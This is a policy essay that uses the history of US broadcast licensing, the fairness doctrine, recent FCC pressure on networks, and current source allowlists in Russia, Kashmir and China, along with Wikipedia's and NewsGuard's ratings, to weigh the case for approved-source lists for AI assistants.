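If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, listeners may hear neither clearly. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the licensing system that grew out of this problem in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (*NBC*, 1943).

The first regular American stations opened in 1921. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *NBC*, the Secretary of Commerce at first put them all on two frequencies, and later opened 96 channels. By November 1925 there were almost 600 stations, every channel was in use, and 175 more applicants were waiting. A court had ruled in 1923 that the Secretary couldn't refuse a licence because of interference, and in 1926 another court found that he couldn't hold stations to their assigned frequencies either. Almost 200 new stations started up over the next seven months and used whatever frequencies they liked.

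Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to grant licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing in 1934.

The broadcasters in *NBC* challenged FCC rules about contracts between networks and local stations. They argued that the commission should act only as a traffic officer, keeping stations from interfering with each other. The Court replied that Congress had also made the FCC responsible for "the composition of that traffic". If two applicants with enough money and technical skill wanted the same frequency, the FCC had to compare the services they would offer. The Court also rejected the broadcasters' free speech argument, because it implied that the government violated the rights of every applicant it turned down.

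*NBC* therefore argued first that somebody has to prevent interference, and then that the same body may judge which speakers would serve the public best. The argument for an allowlist depends much more on the second claim than on the first.

### The fairness doctrine and *Red Lion*

The FCC also told licence holders how to treat controversial subjects. Under its fairness doctrine, stations had to cover public issues adequately and reflect opposing views fairly, at their own expense if no sponsor would pay. Under rules adopted in 1967, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's character during a discussion of a public issue had a week to notify that person, provide a script or tape and offer time to reply. News programmes were exempt from this requirement.

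The U.S. Supreme Court case *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) began with a programme on a Pennsylvania radio station. The journalist Fred Cook had written a book criticising the Republican politician Barry Goldwater, and on the programme the preacher Billy James Hargis accused Cook of making false charges and working for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook demanded free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

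The Court upheld the order. It reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, the ten who get licences have no better right to speak than the other 90. The government may therefore treat the ten as proxies for their communities and require them to let others be heard. The Court held that the rights of viewers and listeners mattered more than those of broadcasters.

The station had warned that such duties would make broadcasters avoid controversy. The Court called this danger "at best speculative", but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the amount or quality of coverage. It also noted that the case did not involve the government banning a programme or imposing an official view, either of which would have raised more serious questions.

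*Red Lion* supports an ordinary allowlist less than it seems to. The Court allowed the government to exclude most speakers, but it also approved duties that made licensees share their access. A list-keeper who excludes unknown sources and has no duty to share access with them relies on only the first half of this argument.

### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the scarcity argument ten years before *Red Lion*. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) summarises his objection. Almost everything in an economy is scarce, including land, and nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same plot at the same time. Society solves that problem by giving someone the right to the plot and letting people buy and sell that right. Coase thought the government could do the same with frequencies, without asking what a buyer planned to say. He compared the FCC to a federal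 commission that decided who could publish a newspaper in each town, an arrangement Americans would reject at once.

Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that regulators limit conflicts by restricting how people use frequencies, but that owners can also limit them through prices. The FCC began to auction some licences in 1994.

Coase thought Congress had reasoned badly, but the economist Thomas Hazlett later argued that it had acted deliberately. In 1926, an Illinois judge had protected an established station by ordering a newer one to keep 50 kilocycles away, so the courts were already starting to create something like property rights. In Hazlett's account, Congress stepped in because licensing suited both the established broadcasters, who got protection from newcomers, and politicians, who got some authority over the new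 medium. This was much like the English government's bargain with the Stationers' Company.

Moss and Fein give a different account of the motive. They found that members of Congress worried constantly about a few owners controlling public opinion. Representative Luther Johnson argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, others could still start new ones, but if it bought the radio stations, the public would be helpless. Moss and Fein add that letting keen voters buy the votes of apathetic ones would also solve a scarcity problem in the economic sense, but that nobody would accept a market in votes.

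Coase showed that scarcity alone doesn't require anyone to judge speakers. But a rich buyer could acquire most of the frequencies, so a market needs some protection against concentration. A limit on how many stations one company may own provides this, and officials can enforce it without reviewing any programmes. Shared use is another option. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports keeping some frequencies open to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi, alongside licensed ones.

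### How politicians used the fairness doctrine

Cook's complaint was part of a wider campaign. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in a 1976 book that the Democratic National Committee had subsidised Cook's book about Goldwater and helped organise demands for reply time. The committee counted more than 1,000 letters to stations during the 1964 election campaign, and these had produced almost 1,700 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, a former official in the Kennedy administration, told Friendly that the strategy was "to challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until it became too expensive for them to continue.

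Richard Nixon's White House threatened broadcasters with the loss of their licences. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, Nixon said in a taped conversation that the paper would have trouble renewing its television stations' licences. Within months, groups that included some of his associates challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The company kept both, but the dispute lowered its share price and cost it a great deal in legal fees.

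The rules also did some good. In Jackson, Mississippi, the television station WLBT had shut out supporters of civil rights, and it lost its licence after a long legal fight by Black residents and the United Church of Christ. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations that ran cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast warnings about smoking, and cigarette consumption fell over the next few years. In both cases, a regulator gave the public information that broadcasters had a reason to leave out.

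A right of reply would be much easier to abuse now that a swarm of AI personas could do the organisers' work. A list-keeper required to answer every complaint would either give in to the best-equipped complainers or start choosing whose complaints to read.

### What happened to radio after 1987

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged coverage of controversial issues. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August. The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted until 2000.

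Repeal made it possible to test whether the doctrine discouraged coverage, which *Red Lion* had called speculative. Hazlett and David Sosa (1997), writing in the Journal of Legal Studies, tracked the formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995. The share of AM stations with an informational format, which they defined as news, talk or public affairs, rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The share on FM rose much less. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had probably suppressed the kind of programming it was supposed to encourage.

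Repeal is only one possible cause of the large rise on AM. Music had been moving to FM, where it sounded better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had made it cheap to distribute a talk show nationwide, and Rush Limbaugh's show, which went national in 1988, showed how popular one could be. Repeal also applied to every station at once, so no stations remained under the doctrine for comparison. The rise was much smaller on FM, where the doctrine had applied just as much, which suggests that something specific to AM caused a good part of the change.

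A station's format is also weak evidence of what its listeners learn. A talk station that presents one side all day counts as informational, and much of the growth was in conservative talk radio. The study is reasonable evidence that the doctrine reduced the amount of political talk, but it doesn't show that listeners heard a better range of views after it ended.

### Public broadcasters that stayed independent

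Some broadcasters have kept a good deal of independence from the governments that created them, which is evidence against the fourth premise, that someone will capture or abuse the list-keeper's position. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the BBC let the leader of the opposition answer the prime minister on air, despite government pressure.

People usually credit the BBC's independence to three features. Its charter sets out its purposes and guarantees its independence for about ten years at a time, so a new government can't easily rewrite them. Households pay for it through a licence fee, which makes its income less dependent on annual budgets. And ministers choose only some of its board members. But the government appoints the chair and has the final say on the fee. In 2023 the BBC's chair, Richard Sharp, resigned after an inquiry found that he had failed to disclose his role in helping Boris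 Johnson get a loan while Johnson was prime minister.

Germany has stronger protections. An independent commission calculates how much money public broadcasters need, and politicians can depart from its figure only for limited reasons. When the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an 86-cent increase in the monthly broadcasting fee in 2020, the Constitutional Court put the increase into effect anyway. In 2014 the same court ruled that politicians and people close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on the bodies that supervise the broadcaster ZDF. The case arose after conservative politicians on one of those bodies forced out ZDF's editor-in-chief.

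Public broadcasters are much easier to capture where politicians control their appointments or money. At the end of 2015, Poland's government gave a minister the power to appoint the heads of public television, and the broadcaster soon became the government's mouthpiece. The US Congress used to approve money for public broadcasting two years ahead to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025, at President Donald Trump's request, Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down. The political scientist Chris Hanretty compared 36 public broadcasters and found that those with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

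A public list-keeper could copy the German arrangements, with an income set by an independent commission, a limit on political appointees and courts willing to enforce both. It would still be riskier than a public broadcaster, because a broadcaster adds one source without restricting the others. In the early 1930s, the BBC was legally independent of the government, but it was also Britain's only broadcaster. When it refused to let Winston Churchill give a talk on India, an issue on which he disagreed with his party's leaders, he had no other station to go to.

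### What the FCC has done since 2025

Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Under Carr, the FCC has used three kinds of pressure on broadcasters without taking away any network-owned station's licence.

The FCC has a policy against deliberately distorting the news but had seldom enforced it. Within days of taking over, Carr revived complaints against stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC that his predecessor had dismissed, but did not revive a dismissed complaint against a Fox station. The CBS complaint was about the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. CBS handed over the full transcript, which showed that two of its programmes had used different parts of the same answer.

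An advocacy group later petitioned the FCC over the policy, but the agency dismissed the petition (Law360, *FCC Turns Away Effort To Repeal News Distortion Rules*). In September 2026 an appeals court declined to force the FCC to act, because the petitioners had other remedies (Coats 2026, *DC Circuit Won't Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy*).

**Merger conditions.** CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval in 2025 to merge with the film company Skydance. Trump had sued CBS over the Harris interview, and Paramount paid $16 million to settle in early July. Many lawyers thought the case was weak, but a company waiting for approval has a reason to settle even a case it expects to win. The FCC approved the merger three weeks later, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes.

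**Threats to licences.** In September 2025 Carr criticised remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said the FCC could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". Two companies that own many ABC affiliates dropped the show, and ABC suspended it for several days. One of the two companies, Nexstar, was seeking FCC approval for a large merger.

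The FCC went further in April 2026, when it ordered an early review of the licences of all eight stations that ABC owns. CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* reports that the renewals would have come two to five years before the licences expired. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), the agency had not ordered an early review in more than half a century. The agency said it was investigating whether diversity programmes at ABC's owner, Disney, broke equal employment rules, and it has denied in court that this was a pretext. But *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) notes that the order came one day after Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel.

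ABC had given in twice before. It agreed in December 2024 to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit, and it suspended Kimmel the following year. This time Disney sued, and on 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the review. She wrote that this was "not a close case" and that ABC would probably succeed in showing unlawful retaliation. She also found, as quoted in *Reason*, that the risk of losing a licence was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". She accepted that the FCC may enforce the law, but said it may not do so to punish speech it dislikes. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC will appeal.

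Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency "a paper tiger" after the ruling and urged other broadcasters to fight back. Fighting back is easier for Disney than for the owner of one small station. The ruling came seven months after the order, and a former Florida prosecutor told Commander that the threat may already have had its intended effect, even if no station ever loses its licence.

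These events support the fourth premise for lists required by law. The officials who control the licences have not needed to revoke any, because the cost of a review and uncertainty about its outcome are often enough to pressure broadcasters. The vague 1927 standard also helps them. In *NBC*, the Supreme Court accepted "public interest" as a workable guide for choosing between applicants, but according to Reason, Carr thinks it rules out programming he considers biased against the president. A law that told AI companies to use only "trustworthy" sources would give officials similar discretion.

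### Is attention the new spectrum?

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. If attention is now the scarce resource, the argument in *Red Lion* could be updated as follows: a million sources want to reach a voter who has time for ten, so somebody must choose, and it is better for a responsible body to choose than for whoever publishes the most to do so.

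The comparison with radio holds in some ways. An AI answer can use only a few sources, so each one displaces another. Flooding also resembles radio interference. The Court in *NBC* wrote of the chaos of 1926 that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard", and a genuine fishing captain has much the same problem in a forum full of invented ones.

But this part of the comparison supports only the first step in *NBC*. A rule against posing as a thousand people is like a limit on a transmitter's power, because it restricts how much of the channel one speaker can take up, whatever the speaker says. The forum doesn't need a regulator to decide which captains are worth hearing.

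The comparison fails at the second step. If a city has only ten frequencies, everyone there has to choose from the same ten stations. But ten readers with time for ten sources each could follow 100 different sources between them without interfering with one another. Spectrum also had no owner when Congress claimed control of it, whereas each reader's attention already belongs to that reader. Applied to attention, Coase's solution of giving somebody the right to decide would therefore give that right to the reader.

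Prices wouldn't settle the matter, however. Readers already give advertisers much of their attention in return for free services, and the highest bidder for a voter's attention may be a fishing lobby. This is a version of Moss and Fein's objection about votes. It is a good reason to limit what money can buy before an election, for instance by requiring assistants to disclose paid placements, but it doesn't justify an official list of sources.

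Verified trust is scarce in a different sense from broadcast frequencies, because the limit is the work of checking sources. A list-keeper with a small staff has to decide which applicants to check first, but approving one honest newspaper doesn't take a place from another, and every applicant could pass. A shortage of staff can therefore justify making applicants wait, but not a permanent limit on how many sources the list admits.

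American courts have mostly refused to apply the scarcity argument outside broadcasting. The Supreme Court rejected a right of reply for newspapers in 1974, although many cities had only one paper. In 1997 it declined to treat the internet like radio because space online was hardly scarce. Moss and Fein accept that the original case for regulating radio may lapse if new technology removes the limit on the number of voices.

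The argument from scarcity applies better to AI assistants than to sources. Moss and Fein think that Congress regulated radio because it was scarce and politically powerful, and a handful of assistants may one day meet both conditions. The number of assistants has no physical limit, though, so competition could still increase it. If it doesn't, the history of radio is a reason to prefer rules that a court can check without judging anyone's opinions, such as limits on mergers between the companies that run assistants. A general duty to serve the public interest would put those companies in the same position as ABC's stations in April 2026.

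## Allowlists and source ratings in force today

Governments, companies and volunteers already keep lists of online sources, and some of these lists restrict people much more than others. When Russia restricts mobile internet, a phone can open only the sites on the state's list. By contrast, someone who disagrees with Wikipedia's rating of a newspaper can still read the newspaper.

| List | List-keeper | What an unlisted source loses |
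|---|---|---|
| Russia, since 2025 | A ministry, the security services and phone companies | Everyone on a restricted mobile connection |
| Kashmir, early 2020 | The regional government | Nearly everyone in the region |
| China, since the mid-2010s | The internet regulator | Republication on other sites and apps |
| Wikipedia's source assessments | Volunteer editors | Nothing automatic |
| NewsGuard's ratings | A private company | Some advertising |
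| Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act | Large platforms, with help from regulators | A day's notice before a platform restricts its posts |

None of the three governments introduced its list because of AI, so the lists are poor evidence that fear of AI manipulation leads to allowlists. They are, however, good evidence of what officials do with such lists.

### Russia's list of sites that survive a shutdown

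Russia's list grew out of air defence. Ukrainian drones often carry modems with Russian SIM cards and navigate by the mobile network, so the authorities began shutting down mobile internet. The Bell's *How Putin’s allies benefit from internet shutdowns* cites a monitoring project that counted two shutdowns in April 2025, 69 in May and 2,129 in August. During a shutdown, people often couldn't order a taxi or pay by card.

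In August, Russia's digital ministry and the phone companies agreed on a way to keep essential services running at normal speed, Meduza's *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online* (2025) reported. The ministry published the first list on 5 September. It included government services, online marketplaces, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger MAX, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). The ministry presented the list as a way to reduce inconvenience, not as a defence against false information.

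Officials have described the selection of sites in different ways. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in September 2025 that the list followed a rating of Russia's most popular sites (Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025)). The ministry has also said that federal and regional authorities propose entries and the security agencies must approve them (Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026)). Kolomychenko (2025), in *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?*, found no official way to apply. The only private companies on the list by then had excellent Kremlin connections. One was the social media company VK, whose head is the son of a Kremlin deputy chief of staff. The Bell reports that businesses had pushed for the list and that the Kremlin soon used it to reward loyal ones.

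Russia's whitelist requires loyalty to the state partly through technical rules. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, explains that a listed service must generally keep its servers in Russia and stop users from hiding their internet address. Russian law also obliges listed services to share information with state agencies, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). The head of the parliamentary committee on information policy said MAX was on the list because it cooperates with state bodies.

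Popularity and daily necessity don't explain some of the later entries. In April 2026 the ministry added Duma TV, the Federal Cossack Society and Solovyov Live, the channel of the propagandist Vladimir Solovyov (Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to white list of sites* (2026)). It also added Ruviki, a Russian encyclopedia that began as a copy of Wikipedia. The list was meant to keep taxis and banks working, but it now also determines which news and reference works people can read on their phones.

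Kolomychenko thought in December 2025 that the list was unlikely to become the norm soon. Russia has more than six million companies and sole traders, most of them with websites, and the filtering equipment probably couldn't handle a list of all those sites. The authorities avoided this problem by leaving most of them off. In July 2026 only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, ran without restrictions, according to figures Aris cites from the network-monitoring firm Vigo. In three regions on the Ukrainian border the figure was about 12%. By November the list had just over 900 services, and Shadayev said it had almost reached its technical limit. Kolomychenko's objection may still hold for wired connections, which the state has restricted much less.

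### How Russia tightened the list

Allowlists are harder to evade than blocklists. A virtual private network (VPN) gets past a blocklist as long as the censor hasn't found its server. Under an allowlist, a phone can't reach that server unless its IP address is approved. But many websites share an address with unrelated sites, because they rent space from the same hosting firm or use the same company to deliver their pages. If a phone company allows an address because an approved shop uses it, everything else at that address may get through too, including a VPN.

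In August 2026 Russia's digital development ministry asked hosting firms, content delivery companies and web-protection services to move allowlisted sites into separate subnets, blocks of addresses that a network can treat as a unit. Phone companies could then open only those blocks. The stated aim was to stop unapproved organisations from using allowlisted addresses, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had already approved the plan.

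An industry source told the Russian business outlet RBC that some firms register as an online shop, pass the check and add a VPN afterwards. Separate subnets don't solve this problem, so to catch these firms the state has to keep checking the sites it has approved, as well as excluding the rest.

RBC reported in October that the ministry was drafting uniform rules for admitting sites to the list. Кондратьева (2026), in *В России появятся единые правила внесения сайтов в белый список*, summarises the reasons one source gave. Businesses had complained that they couldn't understand how sites were selected, and the FSB had complained about VPNs and banned material on the networks of listed sites. Each phone company also kept its own list, to which it added its partners and its own services, so the companies that operated the state list were still able to favour themselves.

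Written rules would help an excluded company only if someone independent could enforce them. Protest hasn't worked either. Human Rights Watch reports that authorities in 40 cities refused to allow demonstrations against the restrictions in March 2026, citing obstacles such as snow and tree inspections.

The state may be able to stop drones, the stated danger, without a list of approved websites. Aris reports that the chief executive of VimpelCom, a large phone company, proposed giving full access to any subscriber whom an operator could confidently identify as a person. By then the list had become useful for other purposes, so the authorities are less likely to give it up when the drones stop coming.

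### Kashmir's list and the sites that did not work

India cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir on 5 August 2019, when it removed the region's special constitutional status. On 10 January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that an indefinite shutdown was unlawful and ordered the government to review it. The regional government responded with a list of 153 approved sites and services on 18 January and extended it to 301 entries six days later.

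This list was more closely connected to manipulation than Russia's. *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir* (Lakshané and Waghre, 2020) quotes official orders that justified the blackout by citing terrorism, "rumour-mongering" and the "spread of fake news", among other dangers. The orders banned social media and VPNs and limited mobile connections to 2G, which is too slow for video.

Lakshané and Waghre then tested what a resident could do with the list. They removed duplicates, invalid addresses and entries too vague to test, then tried each of the remaining 270 websites with everything else blocked. Only 58 were usable, 68 worked in part, and 144 didn't work. They didn't test phone apps, which often fetch their data from other addresses.

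Most of the failures happened because websites load content from many addresses, and the officials had listed only the main ones. A typical page on a phone makes about 70 separate requests for its text, images and functions, many of them to other domains. Customers of ICICI Bank could open its home page but couldn't log in, because the login page was on an unlisted subdomain. None of the four email services worked. The list included Google's British and Canadian sites but not its Indian one. The site of the region's own Public Works Department was among the few that loaded perfectly, because it used nothing from other domains.

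The list also restricted access to news. It named 60 news sites, of which 19 were usable and 17 partly usable. Search engines showed a few lines from unlisted pages, but readers couldn't open the pages. Residents therefore had few ways to check a rumour they heard from a neighbour, which is a serious flaw in a measure aimed at rumours.

Officials kept adding sites, and by 25 February the list had 1,674, according to Scroll.in's *Jammu and Kashmir*. The order of 4 March did not mention the list. Scroll.in took this to mean residents could now visit any site, and The Wire (2020) also noted the omission. The Internet Society's shutdown database entry, *Internet suspended in Jammu and Kashmir, India*, says that a later order in 2020 still enforced the list. The two news reports deserve more weight on the March order because Scroll.in and The Wire examined its text at the time, although officials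 could have brought the list back later.

If the news reports are right, the list lasted about seven weeks, while the speed limit on mobile data lasted until February 2021. The courts probably explain part of the difference from Russia. The Supreme Court had required the government to keep reviewing its restrictions, and each order had an expiry date, so officials had to decide repeatedly whether to continue. The list was also impractical, which made it easier to abandon than one that worked.

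### China's register of approved news

China's register applies to companies rather than directly to readers. Under the *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated by DigiChina, sites and apps may reprint news only from central news organisations or others that the state has approved. "News" covers politics, economics, military and foreign affairs and sudden public incidents. A reprint must name the original source, author and title, as well as the editor responsible, and must not distort the meaning. A company that breaks the rule risks a warning, a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) and, in serious cases, a suspension of its news updates, which would hurt a large platform much more than the fine.

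Some of these requirements would suit a defence against manipulation, since they let readers trace a story to its origin. But the register has a broader purpose, which according to China Media Project's *China Updates Rules on Reposting News* (2021) is to ensure the Communist Party's "guidance of public opinion" by keeping news under politically trusted control from the start. Shen, in *Beijing updates list of approved news sources*, describes the register as an exhaustive directory for platforms. It excludes foreign media and ordinary accounts on the social networks WeChat and Weibo, however accurate they are.

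China Media Project (2025) counts 340 outlets on the register in 2016, 1,358 in 2021 and 1,456 in August 2025. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* (2025) counts 1,459 in the latest version. Most of the recent additions were local government outlets, and the number of central ones stayed at 286. Although the list has quadrupled in length, its members still answer to the same party. On a subject that the party cares about, agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than a report from one.

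Meanwhile, two of the more independent outlets disappeared from the register. Caixin, a privately funded financial magazine known for its investigations, was on the 2016 version but not the next one. AP reported that the regulator said it removed outlets to preserve the list's "seriousness and credibility". In 2025 the magazine Sanlian Life Weekly lost its place after publishing sensitive reports on floods in Beijing and on police who made arrests outside their region. Both stories also vanished from Chinese platforms.

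The timing suggests that Sanlian was removed for its reporting, although poor performance is also an official ground for removal and is vague enough to cover almost anything. Readers can still go to a delisted magazine's own website, but delisting cuts the magazine off from the much larger audience that reads news on other sites and apps. Every magazine still on the register can see what happened. China never presented the register as temporary, so it was not tied to an emergency whose end might have led the government to abolish it.

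### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

A public page on English Wikipedia summarises what volunteer editors think of several hundred frequently discussed sources. Its main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source for facts, and the software warns anyone who tries. A source's absence from the page implies nothing about its quality. Editors judge unlisted sources case by case, so the page is a set of ratings with a small blocklist rather than an allowlist.

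The rating process starts when a Wikipedia editor asks about a source on a public noticeboard and others post examples of its mistakes, corrections or good work. Editors are supposed to judge the source on its editorial oversight and reputation for checking facts, not on its politics. For an important decision, someone opens a formal request for comments, which usually runs for about 30 days. An editor who took no part then weighs the arguments against Wikipedia's policies and writes a summary, which can limit the rating to certain subjects. In 2024, for example, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but did not apply that rating to every subject.

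Anyone can challenge the summary or start a new discussion, though editors soon lose patience with people who bring no new evidence. The page links to past discussions, so a critic can see who argued what. A rated organisation has no special right of appeal. Dozens of Jewish groups asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, to act on the ADL decision, and it replied that it doesn't intervene in such matters. Lobbying the foundation is therefore unlikely to change a rating, but a wrongly rated source has to persuade the same community that rated it.

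An outsider who wants to change a rating has to persuade volunteers or pose as them. A few dozen people may decide an important case, so a small organised group can affect the outcome, and that group could consist of AI personas. Governments have other means, such as seeking information about editors. In August 2025 two Republican leaders of a US House committee asked the foundation for records about editors, including identifying details. Most editors use pseudonyms, and those who fear exposure may avoid contentious discussions.

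Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found that Wikipedia's citations lean moderately towards liberal news outlets, and that differences in factual reliability did not explain the lean. They studied what articles cite, so the ratings page may be only one cause of the lean. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of references pointed to sources the community had rejected. This shows that editors enforce their ratings well, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are right, because the study used them as its standard.

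### NewsGuard and its dispute with the US government

NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news sites. It has used nine criteria to give sites a total score out of 100, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
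| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names those in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Gives information about its writers | 5 |

Under these weights, a site that failed only the most important criterion, by repeatedly publishing falsehoods, would still score 78. Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but a reader who sees only the total can miss the fact they most need, that the site repeatedly publishes falsehoods. The last four criteria, worth 25 points, are about disclosure, and a well-funded propaganda site could earn many of those points by inventing an editor and some writers.

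NewsGuard contacts publishers before it marks them down and publishes their responses with its reasons. Publishers often fix a fault and ask for a new score. NewsGuard decides these requests itself, so a publisher that thinks the analysts are biased has to complain in public or persuade NewsGuard's customers to leave.

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it considers liberal bias, calculated that NewsGuard scores left-leaning outlets roughly 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The gap could come from bias, real differences in quality or the choice of outlets, and we can't tell which from an average. Hause Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings by different experts and found that they mostly agreed. This is evidence against NewsGuard being unusually biased, but the raters could share a bias if they have similar training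 and read the same criticism.

NewsGuard seems to have little direct power over what readers believe. In a field experiment with more than 3,000 Americans, Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2022) had some participants install a browser extension that showed NewsGuard's ratings next to links. On average, the ratings didn't measurably improve the quality of the news people read or correct their false beliefs, although the heaviest readers of unreliable news did shift toward better sources. The ratings have more influence over advertisers, who can buy allowlists of approved sites from NewsGuard and advertise only on those. A site left off these lists can lose income even if it keeps all its readers.

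That is also where the US government applied pressure. In November 2024, shortly before he took over the FCC, Brendan Carr wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about their work with NewsGuard. He suggested using NewsGuard might affect their legal protection when they remove users' posts. The FTC followed in 2025 with its demand for records and the merger condition that effectively stops the advertising company Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

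The government and NewsGuard each accuse the other of something that critics of allowlists predict. The government is concerned that a few advertising agencies relied on the same ratings and could together cut off a publisher's revenue. NewsGuard is concerned that officials are punishing it for its opinions. Both dangers can exist at once. But if agencies coordinated a boycott, the FTC could forbid the coordination and leave each advertiser free to buy whatever ratings it wanted. Barring a large customer from using one rater's judgments goes further, and it gives other raters a reason to be careful with outlets that have allies in government.

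### Europe's day of notice for recognised media

The European Media Freedom Act gives media organisations a modest privilege on the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 18, which has applied since August 2025, requires these platforms to let a media organisation declare that it meets certain conditions: it discloses its ownership, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, answers to a regulator or a widely recognised system of self-regulation, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review.

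If the platform accepts the declaration, it usually has to give its reasons before it restricts the organisation's content for breaking the platform's own rules. The organisation then gets 24 hours to reply. The platform doesn't have to wait when it acts under some other duties, such as those on illegal content. Someone without the status can still publish and be read, but may get the reasons only after the platform has acted.

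The platform decides whether to accept a declaration. If it reasonably doubts that the organisation is properly regulated, it has to ask the relevant national regulator or self-regulatory body. This could help an honest newspaper that a platform had misjudged, but it also gives governments that control their regulators a way to influence the decision. Dragomir's survey suggests such governments are common in the EU. A small newspaper that criticised one of them might struggle to get confirmation, while a friendly newspaper might get it at once.

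Media organisations have better routes of appeal here than under the other lists. Platforms must prioritise their complaints. If a platform keeps restricting an organisation without good grounds, it must discuss the problem in good faith, and the organisation can take the outcome to a board of European regulators. Organisations can also use outside mediators and dispute bodies. Platforms must publish yearly figures on the declarations they refuse, but there is little evidence so far about how often they accept impostors or turn away genuine media.

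Critics of the proposal feared that propaganda outlets would claim the status. A wrong decision does less harm than it would on an allowlist, because the impostor gains only a day, but a day can matter a lot just before a vote. A false story released 48 hours before a referendum could stay up for half the remaining time, unless the platform could act under its separate duty to limit risks to elections.

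### Do ratings make people too confident?

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that centralised fact-checking invites more confidence than it deserves, especially when an AI does the work. To know that a filter is reliable, its designers have to know that what it rejected was misleading, and they can't use the filter itself to confirm that. They can check its decisions by hand, but only for a tiny fraction of what it handles.

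Deferring to experts doesn't fully solve this problem. Scientists agree on facts that people rarely need checked, such as that the Sun is a star. On harder questions, an apparent consensus may leave out dissenters or reflect a compromise that some experts accepted for practical reasons. The paper favors having many human intermediaries correct one another openly, including journalists and scientists who explain research to the public. AI would join them, with no special right to overrule the others.

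Some experimental evidence supports the worry about confidence. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked those too. An allowlist might have a stronger effect, because it implies to readers that someone has approved everything they see.

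Defenders of ratings can reply that unchecked sources mislead far more people than raters' mistakes do. A 2024 study of Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand seems to support them. It estimated that posts fact-checkers had not flagged reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine by about 2.3 percentage points. Flagged posts reduced it by about 0.05 points, mainly because far fewer people saw them.

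But much of the unflagged material came from respected outlets. One of the most viewed stories, from the Chicago Tribune, reported that a doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. The story was accurate, but many readers probably drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* uses almost the same case to show that true information can mislead, because a death that follows a vaccination was not necessarily caused by it. The newspaper would have passed a source rating, so the study is better evidence for adding context to individual stories, as crowd-written notes try to do, than for rating more sources.

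The reply is therefore strongest for lookalike sites, invented institutes and other sources that depend on deception. Ratings can warn people about these with little harm to anyone honest. They help much less against a misleading story in a good newspaper, and readers who take approval as proof may be worse off in that case than readers without ratings.

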